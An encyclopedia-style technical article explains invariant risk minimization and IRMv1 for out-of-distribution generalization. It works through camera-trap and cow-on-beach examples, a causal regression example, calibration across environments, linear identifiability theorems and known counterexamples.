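# Invariant risk minimization and its gradient-penalty approximation, IRMv1

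## Training environments and correlations that do not last

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a machine learning method for training a predictive model on data from several sources, in the hope that it will also work on data from a new source. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed looking for features of the input whose relation to the target is the same in every source, and discarding those whose relation changes. The exact version is a hard optimization problem, so in practice people mostly use an approximation called IRMv1, which adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective. Researchers have since argued largely about how well IRMv1 approximates the original.

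The problem IRM is meant to solve is easy to measure. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained an image classifier on photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. All the cameras were in the American Southwest and photographed much the same species. The classifier got 19.06% of new photographs from the training locations wrong, and 41.04% of photographs from new locations. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. Much larger pretrained models still have this problem. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) used African camera-trap images to train a small add-on to CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. The resulting model's accuracy was 84.77% on African images and 16.17% on American ones. Some of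 that drop occurred because the two continents have different animals, so the earlier experiment is better evidence of the effect of scenery.

### Loss, risk and environments

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x and returns a guess about a target y. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the guess is. The square loss is (f(x) − y)². Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, multiply it by ½, which halves every loss but doesn't change which predictor is best. For yes-or-no problems, where the label y is 1 or −1, the usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−f(x)·y)), which is small when f(x) has the same sign as y and is far from zero.

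It helps to know what the best possible predictor looks like under each loss. Take all the cases that share some input x, and suppose the predictor answers c for them. Under the square loss the expected loss is the variance of Y among those cases plus (c − their mean)², so the best answer is the mean. In other words, the best predictor under square loss is the conditional expectation of the label, E[Y | X = x]. Under the logistic loss, setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the log-odds:

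log( Pr[Y = 1 | X = x] / Pr[Y = −1 | X = x] )

If three quarters of the cases with that input have label 1, the best output is log 3, or about 1.10.

An environment, written e, is one of several data sources that share the same variables but have different distributions. It might be a camera location, a country or a year of collection. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss on data from there:

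R^e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e)]

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard way of training. It pools the data from all training environments and finds the single predictor with the lowest average loss. If each environment contributes the same amount of data, this is equivalent to minimizing the sum of the R^e(f). For a neural network, training uses the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the risk with respect to the network's parameters. The gradient points in the direction in which the risk rises fastest, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. IRMv1 uses the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum.

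ERM minimizes risk on the environments at hand. What one would like to minimize is the out-of-distribution risk,

R^OOD(f) = max R^e(f), over all environments e in E_all,

where E_all contains the training environments and every other environment the predictor may meet, including hypothetical ones. Taking the maximum is a choice, and Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, his doctoral thesis, admits its costs. The hardest environment dominates, so R^OOD can fail to separate two predictors that tie there and differ everywhere else. One could average over environments instead, but that takes a probability for each of them, which people rarely have. He also grants ERM its home ground. If future environments are random draws from the same pool as the training ones, and only average performance matters, and nothing else is known about the problem, then ERM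 is about the best anyone can do.

### What shuffling throws away

The standard example in this field is a cow on a beach. It comes from a figure in Beery and colleagues, where a commercial recognition service labels a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence and misses a cow by the sea. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by separating green from beige, but it then fails on a cow standing on sand. Now suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in the first and 90% in the second. If the two sets are kept apart, we can see that the link between cows and grass differs between countries while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. If we shuffle the sets together in equal numbers, 85% of the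 cows are on grass, and we can no longer tell that the percentage differed between countries. Such shuffling is routine because most learning theory assumes that training and test data come from one distribution. The makers of MNIST, the standard benchmark of handwritten digits, carefully mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other.

The cow example has a weakness as an argument against ERM, which Arjovsky himself points out. Shape identifies a cow every time and grass only 80% or 90% of the time, so ERM would learn to use shape if it had unlimited and sufficiently varied photographs. ERM can rely on grass instead because data are limited and networks often have more parameters than training examples. More data does not help in the harder case, where the unstable feature is the better predictor in every training environment.

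### Example 1

The first worked example in the IRM paper is such a case. Write Gaussian(0, v) for a random draw with mean zero and variance v. The data come from three lines, which one can run like a program:

X1 ← Gaussian(0, σ²)
Y ← X1 + Gaussian(0, σ²)
X2 ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is generated by adding noise to Y. The task is to predict Y as α1·X1 + α2·X2 under square loss. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The full set of environments, E_all, is far larger. Its environments may replace the equations for X1 and X2 with anything (X2 ← 1,000,000, for instance) and may change the noise in Y within a finite range.

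With a single input, the least-squares coefficient is the covariance of that input with Y divided by the input's variance. For X1 this is σ²/σ² = 1. For X2 it is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), which depends on σ². With both inputs, X1 and X2 act as two noisy readings of Y, with noise variances σ² and 1, and the regression weights each in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance. The coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) for X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X2.

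| Inputs | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | (1/11, 10/11) | (1/21, 20/21) | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X1 has the same coefficient in every environment. It also has by far the largest training error of the three, 11 times that of the full regression in the first environment and 21 times in the second.

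The order reverses outside the training environments. If X2 is fixed at a million, any rule that gives it weight α2 misses by roughly α2 times a million. Other environments may set X1 to equally extreme values, so the coefficient on X1 must be exactly 1. Ŷ = X1 is therefore the only linear rule with finite out-of-distribution risk, and its error never exceeds the noise in Y. Stable coefficients alone do not make a rule useful, however, since a regression on no inputs has perfectly stable coefficients but always predicts zero.

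### How the usual methods miss X1

The risk of a linear rule in Example 1 has a simple formula:

σ²·[(1 − α1 − α2)² + (1 − α2)²] + α2²

The risk of a fixed rule is linear in σ², so pooling the two training environments equally gives the same risk as a single environment with σ² = 15. ERM therefore returns the regression for that value, with weights of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. If X2 is set to a million, the predictions are off by more than 900,000. These weights are exact population values, so the error does not come from a shortage of data.

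A natural repair is robust optimization, which copies the definition of R^OOD but minimizes the largest risk among the training environments. The bracket in the formula is a sum of squares, so the risk never falls as σ² grows, and the worst training environment is the one with σ² = 20. Minimizing its risk gives (1/21, 20/21), which puts slightly more weight on X2 than pooling does. One can subtract a baseline from each environment's risk so that the noisy one does not dominate. Earlier literature uses the variance of Y as a baseline, which is 20 and 40 here. The environment with σ² = 10 then determines the solution, (1/11, 10/11), a small improvement that still puts most of the weight on X2.

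No other choice of baselines does better. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the minimizer of the worst training risk is a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) of some weighted average of the training risks, with nonnegative weights. The proof restates the problem as minimizing M subject to R^e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every training environment e, where r_e is the baseline. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints. In Example 1, every such average is the risk at some σ² between 10 and 20, so the coefficient on X2 always lies between 10/11 and 20/21. Arjovsky describes this as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The method protects against mixtures of the training environments, but an environment that breaks the link between X2 and Y is not such a mixture.

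Distribution matching comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to transfer a model from a source with labels to a target without them. The method is to find a representation (a function that turns the input into features) whose features have the same distribution in every environment, and to predict from those features. X1 fails this test because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A general linear feature aX1 + bX2 has variance σ²·[(a + b)² + b²] + b², which changes with σ² unless a and b are both zero, so the only linear feature that passes is the constant zero. Some nonlinear features also pass, including the signs of both X1 and X2, but the test gives no basis for choosing the sign of X1 over the sign of X2.

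Some versions match the distribution of the features separately for each value of the target. This does worse on Example 1, because it accepts X2 instead of X1, the feature it should keep. Given Y, X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1 in both training environments, so its distribution matches. The variance of X1 given Y is σ²/2, which is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other, so its distribution does not match.

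Plain matching can go wrong even where no feature is misleading. Arjovsky and colleagues describe two environments that differ only in their share of positive labels, which is 50% in the first and 90% in the second. A classifier that is accurate on the first must call half the cases positive there, and matched features force it to do the same in the second, which limits its accuracy there to 60%. (They give the ceiling as 20%, which looks like a slip, because out of 100 cases, all 50 it calls positive may be right, and so may 10 of the 50 it calls negative.) Ordinary training on the first environment alone would have produced a classifier that also worked in the second. Both failures occur because matching constrains how often a feature takes a given value, which may change for harmless reasons, rather than what the feature's value indicates about Y, which should stay the same.

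Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) had already built a method on that idea in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, and IRM descends from it. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests, for each subset of the input variables, whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in all environments. It then keeps only the variables common to all the subsets that pass. The paper also makes the complaint about shuffling precise by showing that merging environments can shrink the set of variables the method can identify but never enlarge it, and that with a single environment the set is empty.

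In Example 1, the regression on X1 has the same coefficients in both environments, but it fails the requirement on errors because their variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Given enough data, the test rejects all four subsets, including the correct one. The search is also computationally demanding, because each extra variable doubles the number of subsets. Images pose a different problem, because their variables are pixels and no fixed subset of pixels always shows the cow. A method for such data would have to tolerate noise that varies between environments and construct the features it needs, because they are not among the input variables.

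## One classifier optimal in every environment

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input x into a feature h = Φ(x), which may be a number, a vector or anything else. A classifier w then turns the feature into a prediction, so the whole predictor is w∘Φ, which maps x to w(Φ(x)). In a neural network, Φ is usually every layer but the last, and w is the last layer. The literature calls w a classifier even when the target is a number.

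Arjovsky and colleagues say that Φ elicits an invariant predictor w∘Φ across a set of environments if the same w is optimal on top of Φ in all of them:

w ∈ argmin R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all functions w̄, for every environment e

Here argmin stands for the set of minimizers. Since w̄ ranges over all functions of the feature, w has to give the best prediction from Φ in each environment separately, but Φ need not be the best representation. In Example 1, where X1 causes Y and X2 is a noisy copy of Y, keeping X1 alone gives an invariant predictor, because Ŷ = X1 is the best prediction from X1 at both noise levels. The predictor is not invariant if both inputs are kept, because the best weights on them differ between the two environments.

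### The objective

IRM searches over Φ and w together:

minimize Σ R^e(w∘Φ) over the training environments
subject to w ∈ argmin R^e(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e

Without the second line this would be ERM. The constraint admits only invariant predictors, and the sum of risks chooses among them.

Example 1 is small enough to solve by hand if Φ is linear. The best prediction of Y from a feature aX1 + bX2 is the feature times a slope, and the slope is

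σ²(a + 2b) / (σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b²)

The slope is the same at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 or a = −2b. Up to a scale factor, b = 0 gives X1 and a = −2b gives X2 − 2X1, which is uncorrelated with Y, so the best prediction from it is zero. The constraint leaves two linear predictors, Ŷ = X1 with a total training risk of 30 and Ŷ = 0 with a total of 60. Minimizing the total selects Ŷ = X1. ERM's solution has a lower total, 1.875, but it is not invariant.

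IRM sums the risk over only the training environments, so it can choose the wrong invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with a label of 1 or −1 and two inputs that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone. The mean given both inputs changes between environments, so no invariant predictor can use both, and the best candidates are 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2. The distribution of X1 is fixed, but X2 is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. An input of zero carries no information about the label. Under the halved square loss, the risk of 0.3·X1 is therefore 0.47 in every environment, while that of 0.3·X2 is 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks 0.3·X2, although its risk approaches 0.5, the risk of always predicting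 zero, as θ approaches 1/3. More training environments with negative θ would not help, since two are almost always enough here to identify the invariant predictors.

### What has to agree between environments

Under square loss, the definition can be restated in terms of means instead of minimizers. Let E^e[Y | Φ = h] be the mean target among cases in environment e with feature h. Then Φ elicits an invariant predictor exactly when, for every h, this mean is the same in all environments where h occurs.

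To prove it, fix Φ and an environment e. Under square loss, the best single prediction for cases with feature h is their mean target. Since w may be any function, its value at one feature doesn't restrict its value at another. So w is optimal in e exactly when w(h) = E^e[Y | Φ = h] for every h that occurs in e (apart from exceptions of probability zero). If one w is optimal in every environment, any two environments that share h both have mean w(h) there, so their means agree. Conversely, suppose the mean at each h is the same in every environment where h occurs. Setting w(h) to that mean makes w optimal in every environment.

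Kamath and colleagues extend the argument to the logistic loss. The best output for this loss is the log-odds of the label, which increases with the label's mean, so the best outputs agree across environments exactly when the means do. Other losses require a quantity other than the mean to agree. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) considers quantiles, for which the target must fall below the prediction with the same probability in every environment, given the selected inputs. When that probability is one half, the medians must agree, but the means can differ.

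### Calibration in every environment

For yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, the condition takes the form of calibration in every environment. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 0.9 probability of illness are ill. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) consider a classifier for which 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. They take this difference as a sign that the classifier relies on something unstable. If each hospital has equally many of these patients, merging the records hides the problem, because the pooled share is exactly 90%.

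Wald and colleagues call a predictor f calibrated on a set of environments if

E^e[Y | f(X) = α] = α

for every environment e and every value α that f takes there. Under square loss, the functions that satisfy this are exactly the invariant predictors. If w∘Φ is invariant, w(h) is the mean of Y given h in each environment, and averaging over all the features with w(h) = α gives α. In the other direction, if f is calibrated everywhere, use f itself as the representation and let w pass its value through unchanged. The mean of Y given f is then f in every environment, so w is optimal in all of them. Under logistic loss the same holds once one converts the output c to the probability 1/(1 + exp(−c)).

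A predictor can also be wrong in the same way in every environment. If 80% of the cases given an output of 0.9 are positive in every hospital, one can relabel that output as 0.8. Wald and colleagues prove that such relabelling always yields a predictor calibrated in all the environments and doesn't raise the mean squared error in any of them.

Calibration is attractive in practice because one can check it from predictions and outcomes alone. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Wald and colleagues trained 100 models with each of three methods on a digit-recognition task where colour is a strong clue in training but misleading at test time. They averaged each model's calibration error on held-out data across the training environments.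 Across the models, this average had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for IRMv1's penalty. This strongly supports the calibration interpretation on a task with one planted unstable feature, but their theory covers only linear models with unlimited data. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) later applied calibration to the practical variants of IRM.

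### Hard cases

Suppose Φ maps every input to the same feature. Then w is a single number, and its best value in each environment is the mean of Y there. If those means are equal, this constant representation is invariant and its predictor is perfectly calibrated, but it makes the same prediction for every input. If the means differ, even the constant representation is not invariant, and there may be no invariant predictor.

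A representation can also keep plenty of information and still not help predict the label. Kamath and colleagues use two features that each take the values 1 and −1. One disagrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, while the other's rate varies. The product of the features is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't. This product is invariant because positive and negative labels are equally common whether or not the features match. For the same reason, the best prediction from it is zero. Minimizing the sum of risks rules out such representations as long as a better invariant one exists.

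Environments that do not overlap are a bigger problem. Suppose Example 1 has a third input, X3, which records the environment's noise level, 10 or 20. If Φ keeps all three inputs, no feature value occurs in both environments, so the condition on means holds trivially. The classifier can use X3 to choose the best weights for each environment. This w is optimal in both environments, and its total risk of 1.861 is the lowest that any predictor can reach. The constraint does not exclude this predictor, so IRM returns it, as ERM would, and X2 still gets most of the weight.

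Real data often contain an input like X3. For example, a camera trap doesn't move, so the background of a photograph identifies the location. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest assuming that w has a simple form, such as a linear one, in the hope that a simple rule that holds in each environment separately also holds between and beyond them. This assumption cannot be enough if Φ is unrestricted, because Φ could compute the location-specific prediction and w could leave it unchanged. The calibration test doesn't detect this either, since the predictions are calibrated at every training location.

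The definition fails in a different way when the features predict the label perfectly. Suppose an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow. The logistic loss on a cow is 0.0067 at an output of 5 and 0.000045 at an output of 10, and it never reaches zero. No w attains the minimum risk, so strictly, shape does not elicit an invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues repair this by calling Φ invariant if, for every ε > 0, a single w has a risk within ε of the lowest possible value in every environment. Shape meets this condition because the output can be made as large as ε requires. In training, the lack of a minimum means the outputs keep growing after every example is classified correctly. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of the four inventors of IRM, blames this growth for overconfident models.

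A small tolerance is also necessary because data are finite. If the features take a few discrete values, the sample means in two environments will almost never be exactly equal, even when the true means are. Kamath and colleagues expect that no invariant predictor will satisfy the exact constraint in such samples. They propose a fixed ε instead, but leave open how to implement it. With continuous features, by contrast, no feature value occurs twice, so the samples do not overlap, and a w that memorizes every training example is optimal in every environment.

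### Other things one could hold equal

In Example 1, the prediction from X1 is invariant, but its risk changes across environments because the noise in Y varies. IRM is designed to allow this, because noisier targets make prediction less accurate without changing which prediction is best. Several other conditions are also called invariance, and each can conflict with IRM's.

| What must be equal in all environments | Example of disagreement | Which condition fails |
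|---|---|---|
| Distribution of Φ | Φ is a fair coin flip (0 or 1) in both environments; Y = Φ in one and Y = 1 − Φ in the other | IRM's |
| Distribution of Φ given Y | A medical test errs on 10% of the ill and 10% of the healthy; a positive result means a 50% chance of illness where 10% of patients are ill, and 90% where half are | IRM's |
| Risk | Y is always 1 in one environment and always −1 in the other; predicting 0 has a risk of 1 in both and is optimal in neither | IRM's |
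| Whole distribution of Y given Φ | Φ is constant; Y is always 0 in one environment, and 1 or −1 with equal probability in the other | The one on the left |

The medical test shows why matching features within each label is not a safe substitute for IRM. If the share of ill patients were the same in both hospitals, equal error rates would imply, by Bayes' rule, that a positive result indicates the same probability of illness in each. Even then, the matching condition can be far too strict. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a classification problem with a fixed labelling rule and a fixed rate of label noise, where only the frequencies of the inputs vary. A representation that keeps the whole input is invariant in IRM's sense, but for almost all pairs of input distributions, the matching condition rules out every informative representation.

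Equal risks are a reasonable requirement if the noise is the same everywhere. If Y = β·X + N, the risk of the rule β·X is the mean of N², so the correct rule has equal risks whenever that mean is the same in every environment, a fact that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses in a proof. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, make this assumption and require both the least-squares coefficients and the risks to agree. Their condition would reject X1 in Example 1, but it is also harder for a wrong set of variables to satisfy. In their experiments, their tests detected causes more often than the invariant causal prediction of Peters and colleagues. Equal risks would be a poor requirement for hospitals that measure the target with instruments of different quality, because the noise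 would differ between them.

The last row of the table matters only for some targets. When labels are 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of a 1 and determines the whole distribution, so IRM's condition and the stricter one are the same. Wald and colleagues write this shared condition as Y being independent of the environment given Φ, and call any correlation that violates it spurious. For numerical targets, the two conditions differ. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) describes EILLS, a later method for linear models that, like IRM, assumes only an invariant mean.

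An even stricter condition requires the joint distribution of Y and Φ to be the same in every environment. Kamath and colleagues point out that this condition makes the risks equal and would prevent the wrong choice between 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2. But no representation can satisfy it if the share of positive labels differs between environments.

### A minimization inside the constraint

The IRM objective has two levels, because each constraint contains its own minimization. With three training environments, checking whether a given Φ is admissible requires finding the best classifiers in each environment and seeing whether the three sets share a member. For neural networks, this can take three training runs. Each gradient step on Φ then changes the features, so the three sets must be found again. Choosing a step that brings the best classifiers closer together also requires knowing how each environment's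 best classifier responds to a change in Φ.

Admissible representations can also be isolated from each other. In Example 1, consider the features X1 + cX2 for different values of c. By the slope formula, the best classifiers agree only at c = 0, where the feature is X1, and at c = −1/2, where the best prediction is zero. Every feature between these two points breaks the constraint, so gradient descent, which moves in small steps, would have to break it to move from one to the other. At c = 0.1, the best slopes in the two environments are nearly equal, at 0.9828 and 0.9832, but the total training risk is 24.6, down from 30 at c = 0. The exact constraint forbids this feature, but a tolerance wide enough for noisy data might allow it.

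When there are only a few possible inputs, one can solve the problem by listing every representation. Φ matters only through which inputs it merges, so each representation amounts to a way of grouping the inputs. Kamath and colleagues do this for their two binary features, which have four possible combinations. They compute the mean label for every non-empty set of combinations and find three invariant groupings: one that puts all four together, one by the stable feature, and one by the product of the two features. Four inputs can be grouped in 15 ways and ten inputs in 115,975, so listing is impractical for images. Arjovsky and colleagues instead drop the inner minimizations and use a gradient to test whether w is optimal.

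## From invariance to causes and to unseen environments

IRM checks invariance in a few training environments, but its purpose is to predict well in unseen ones. Whether invariance in the training environments implies anything about prediction in unseen ones depends on how environments can differ. Arjovsky and colleagues describe these differences using causal theory, treating every environment as an altered version of one underlying mechanism.

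### Structural equations and valid interventions

A structural equation model is a list of assignments, one for each variable. Each assignment computes its variable from some of the others, called its parents, and a noise term that is independent of the other noise terms. The three lines of Example 1 are such a model, in which X1 is the parent of Y and Y is the parent of X2. A variable's parents are its causes. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children. It must have no loops, so that one can draw a sample by running the assignments in order.

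An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments. In Example 1, X2 ← 0 leaves X1 and Y as they were and cuts the link between Y and X2. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution of inputs and target, which is a new environment. If interventions could do anything at all, prediction would be hopeless, since one of them might replace Y's own assignment with Y ← −X1. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore call an intervention valid only under three conditions:

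- The causal graph still has no loops. In Example 1, X1 ← X2 would create one, because X1 affects Y and Y affects X2.
- The mean of Y given its parents does not change.
- The variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range.

E_all is the set of environments that valid interventions can produce. Invariant causal prediction, introduced by Peters and colleagues, was stricter because it required Y's whole assignment, including its noise, to stay fixed. The bound on the variance keeps R^OOD finite, but it is unnecessary if one subtracts a suitable baseline from each environment's risk.

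Arjovsky and colleagues then state, without proof, that a predictor is invariant across E_all exactly when it has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk, and exactly when it predicts the mean of Y from Y's direct parents. In Example 1, always predicting zero is invariant as long as only the noise level changes, but the valid intervention X1 ← 5 moves the mean of Y to 5, so zero is no longer the best constant. A predictor that relies on X2 fails once X2 has a new assignment. Only Ŷ = X1 is invariant under every valid intervention. In this sense, invariance across all of E_all leads to causes, but IRM trains on only a small part of E_all.

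### What the argument assumes

The case for IRM as a route to low risk in unseen environments has four premises:

- All environments come from valid interventions on one system.
- The training environments are diverse enough to expose the unstable correlations.
- Predictors that are invariant in the training environments are invariant in the others too.
- The invariant predictor with the lowest training risk is also the best one elsewhere.

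Whether environments are valid interventions depends partly on how people assemble the data. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't help identify which relationships are invariant. Splitting a dataset by some variable creates differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can destroy the invariance. If the data of Example 1 are split into cases with positive Y and cases with negative Y, the mean of Y at X1 = 0 is above zero in one part and below zero in the other, so the regression on X1 is no longer invariant. The same problem would arise if hospitals differed in how severe an illness must be before they record it. IRM can't detect this problem because its only evidence is that the best predictors differ between environments.

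### A guarantee for linear models

The 2019 paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 9, covers diversity and transfer together. The target follows

Y = γ·Z1 + ε

where Z1 is a group of unobserved stable variables, γ is a fixed list of weights, and ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of Z1. The d observed inputs are a fixed linear mixture of Z1 and a second group, Z2. In each environment Z2 may depend on Z1 and on ε in a different way. Ordinary regression uses Z2 because it carries information about ε. The theorem also requires that some linear map recover Z1 from the inputs. Example 1 fits this description with Z1 = X1 and Z2 = X2. The data need not be Gaussian, and no causal graph has to exist.

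The representation Φ is a d × d matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. Theorem 9 applies when the training environments are in linear general position of degree r. A linear classifier is then optimal on Φ in every training environment exactly when Φ elicits the same invariant predictor in all environments.

General position has two parts. The number of training environments must exceed d − r + d/r. (The theorem's own wording is "at least", but the assumption it invokes is "more than".) In addition, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

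q_e = E[X^e X^eᵀ]·x − E[X^e ε^e]

must together span more than d − r dimensions, with one such vector for each training environment. The first expectation is the matrix of average products between inputs, and the second is the list of average products between each input and the noise. Roughly, the environments have to differ in more directions than Φ can discard.

To prove this, let v be the weights that the learned predictor puts on the inputs and v* the correct weights, so that Y = v*·X + ε. A linear classifier is optimal under square loss when the average product of its error and each feature is zero. Writing this out with x = v − v* gives Φ·q_e = 0 in each training environment. So every q_e lies in the space of vectors that Φ sends to zero, which has only d − r dimensions. If v differed from v*, general position would make the q_e span more than d − r dimensions, which is impossible,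 so v = v*.

With ten inputs and a rank-1 representation, the number of training environments must exceed 10 − 1 + 10 = 19. With rank 5, it must exceed 10 − 5 + 2 = 7. Each environment in general position removes a degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions, and a higher-rank representation, which discards less of the input, leaves fewer to remove. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic because the required number grows with the number of inputs. A 28 by 28 pixel image and a rank-10 representation would require at least 853 environments.

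They also prove that general position almost always holds once there are enough environments. For any given average products with the noise, the matrices of average products between inputs that violate it form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn matrices would almost never violate it. But real environments often differ in one systematic way rather than at random. General position fails in Example 1, for instance. If r = 1 and x = (−1, 0), which corresponds to always predicting zero, then q_e = −σ²·(1, 2). These vectors all lie on one line however many noise levels one samples, but the condition requires them to span more than one dimension. This is why the combination X2 − 2X1, whose best prediction is zero, satisfied IRM's constraint when the example was solved by hand. IRM still finds Ŷ = X1 there, but only because the zero predictor has a higher training risk. Adding an environment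 with X2 ← 2Y + Gaussian(0, 1) would give a multiple of (1, 4) and eliminate the zero predictor.

### The linear simulation

To test IRM on data of this kind, Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged Example 1 so that X1 and X2 had ten dimensions each. They used three training environments, with a parameter e of 0.2, 2 and 5, and drew 1,000 samples from them in each experiment. They tested eight versions of the problem, covering every combination of three choices: whether e² was the variance of the noise in Y or in X2, whether a ten-dimensional hidden variable influenced X1, Y and X2, and whether the methods received the inputs themselves or a scrambled mixture of them.

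The experiment compared how well IRMv1, ERM and invariant causal prediction recovered the true weights. A good method should find the weights on X1 and put no weight on X2. IRMv1 estimated both most accurately in all eight versions, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction was too cautious and rejected most inputs as causes, which kept its weights on X2 small but made its errors on X1 large.

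By the formula, 20 inputs and a rank-10 representation require at least 13 environments, but IRMv1 had three. It also worked despite the hidden variable, which makes the noise in Y correlate with X1 and so breaks an assumption of the theorem. The theorem's count is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that two environments are often enough, namely in problems where the mean of Y given Φ can match between them only if Φ has isolated the stable features. They leave open which problems those are. Their simulation tests only one way environments can differ, since all three came from varying a single number. They also used the environment with e = 5 to choose the penalty weight.

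### More environments than unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) give a more precise answer on diversity in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They study classification with a label of 1 or −1. Stable features are Gaussian, with a mean of μ_c times the label and a fixed variance. Unstable features are also Gaussian, but their mean, μ_e times the label, and their variance both depend on the environment. The classifier receives a mixture of these features and has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the objective rather than the sample size.

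If the mixture is linear, whether IRM ignores the unstable features depends on the number of training environments. If there are more training environments than unstable features, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the unstable features, so the solution works in every possible environment. If there are at most as many training environments as unstable features, and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation uses unstable features, satisfies the constraint, and has a strictly lower risk than the best predictor based on stable features alone. Since IRM minimizes risk among the predictors that satisfy its constraint, its solution then relies on the unstable features.

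A combination of unstable features can satisfy IRM's constraint in training and still fail in a new environment. Suppose the labels 1 and −1 are equally common and every feature has variance 1. One stable feature has a mean of 1 for label 1 and −1 for label −1. Two unstable features have means (3, 1) for label 1 in the first training environment and (1, 3) in the second, with the signs reversed for label −1. Neither is stable by itself, since the log-odds of the label given the first one alone are 6 times the feature in one environment and 2 times in the other. Their sum, however, has a mean of 4 or −4 and a variance of 2 in both environments, so the log-odds given the sum are 4 times the sum in both. A representation that keeps the stable feature and this sum therefore satisfies the constraint. IRM selects it over the stable feature alone because its classifier has a training error of 0.13%,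 compared with 16%. In a new environment where the unstable features have means (−3, −1) for label 1, that classifier gets 99% of cases wrong. A third training environment with means (2, 1) for label 1 would rule out this representation, because the sum would have a mean of 3 there.

A predictor can be invariant across the training environments and have low training risk without using stable features at all. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with too few environments and sufficiently informative unstable features, some admissible predictor uses only unstable features and still makes fewer training errors than the best stable one. In the example, a predictor that uses only the sum misclassifies 0.23% of cases.

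Their threshold is lower than the one in Theorem 9, which concerns regression. With five stable and five unstable inputs, they need more than five environments, while Theorem 9 requires more than seven. With one stable input and nine unstable ones, their threshold is nine and Theorem 9's is 19. Their threshold also doesn't depend on the number of pixels. They further object that Theorem 9 applies when Φ has rank r, but the IRM objective doesn't guarantee any particular rank.

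It is hard to say how often real problems fall below the threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more unstable features than environments, which is plausible for photographs, where lighting, background, season and camera angle all vary. But their result allows the means of the unstable features to move in any direction. If one common factor drives them all, as in the linear simulation, fewer environments may be enough. Nobody can count the unstable features of a photograph, so users of IRM cannot check in advance whether they have enough environments. For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalized objective but fails far from the training data, regardless of the number of environments.

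### Whether invariance carries over

Arjovsky and colleagues use physics to motivate the step to unseen environments. Newton's apple and the planets obey the same equations, which is a reason to expect other bodies to obey them too. Lopez-Paz draws the opposite lesson from Newton in his later essay on likelihood and truth. He argues that Newtonian theory predicts well wherever its predictions approximate those of relativity, but that this success does not make it true elsewhere.

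Kamath and colleagues turn this worry into a precise counterexample. The label and two features, X1 and X2, each equal 1 or −1, and the features disagree with the label at rates α and β respectively. A number θ between 0 and 1 indexes the environments. As θ rises to 1/4, α stays at 0.1 while β increases continuously from 0 to 0.3. After that, β stays at 0.3 while α increases continuously from 0.1 towards 1. Training on every environment with θ below 1/4 means training on infinitely many environments, and in each the mean label given X1 is 0.8·X1. But at θ = 3/4, α is 0.7, so the mean is −0.4·X1 and the predictor 0.8·X1 usually has the wrong sign.

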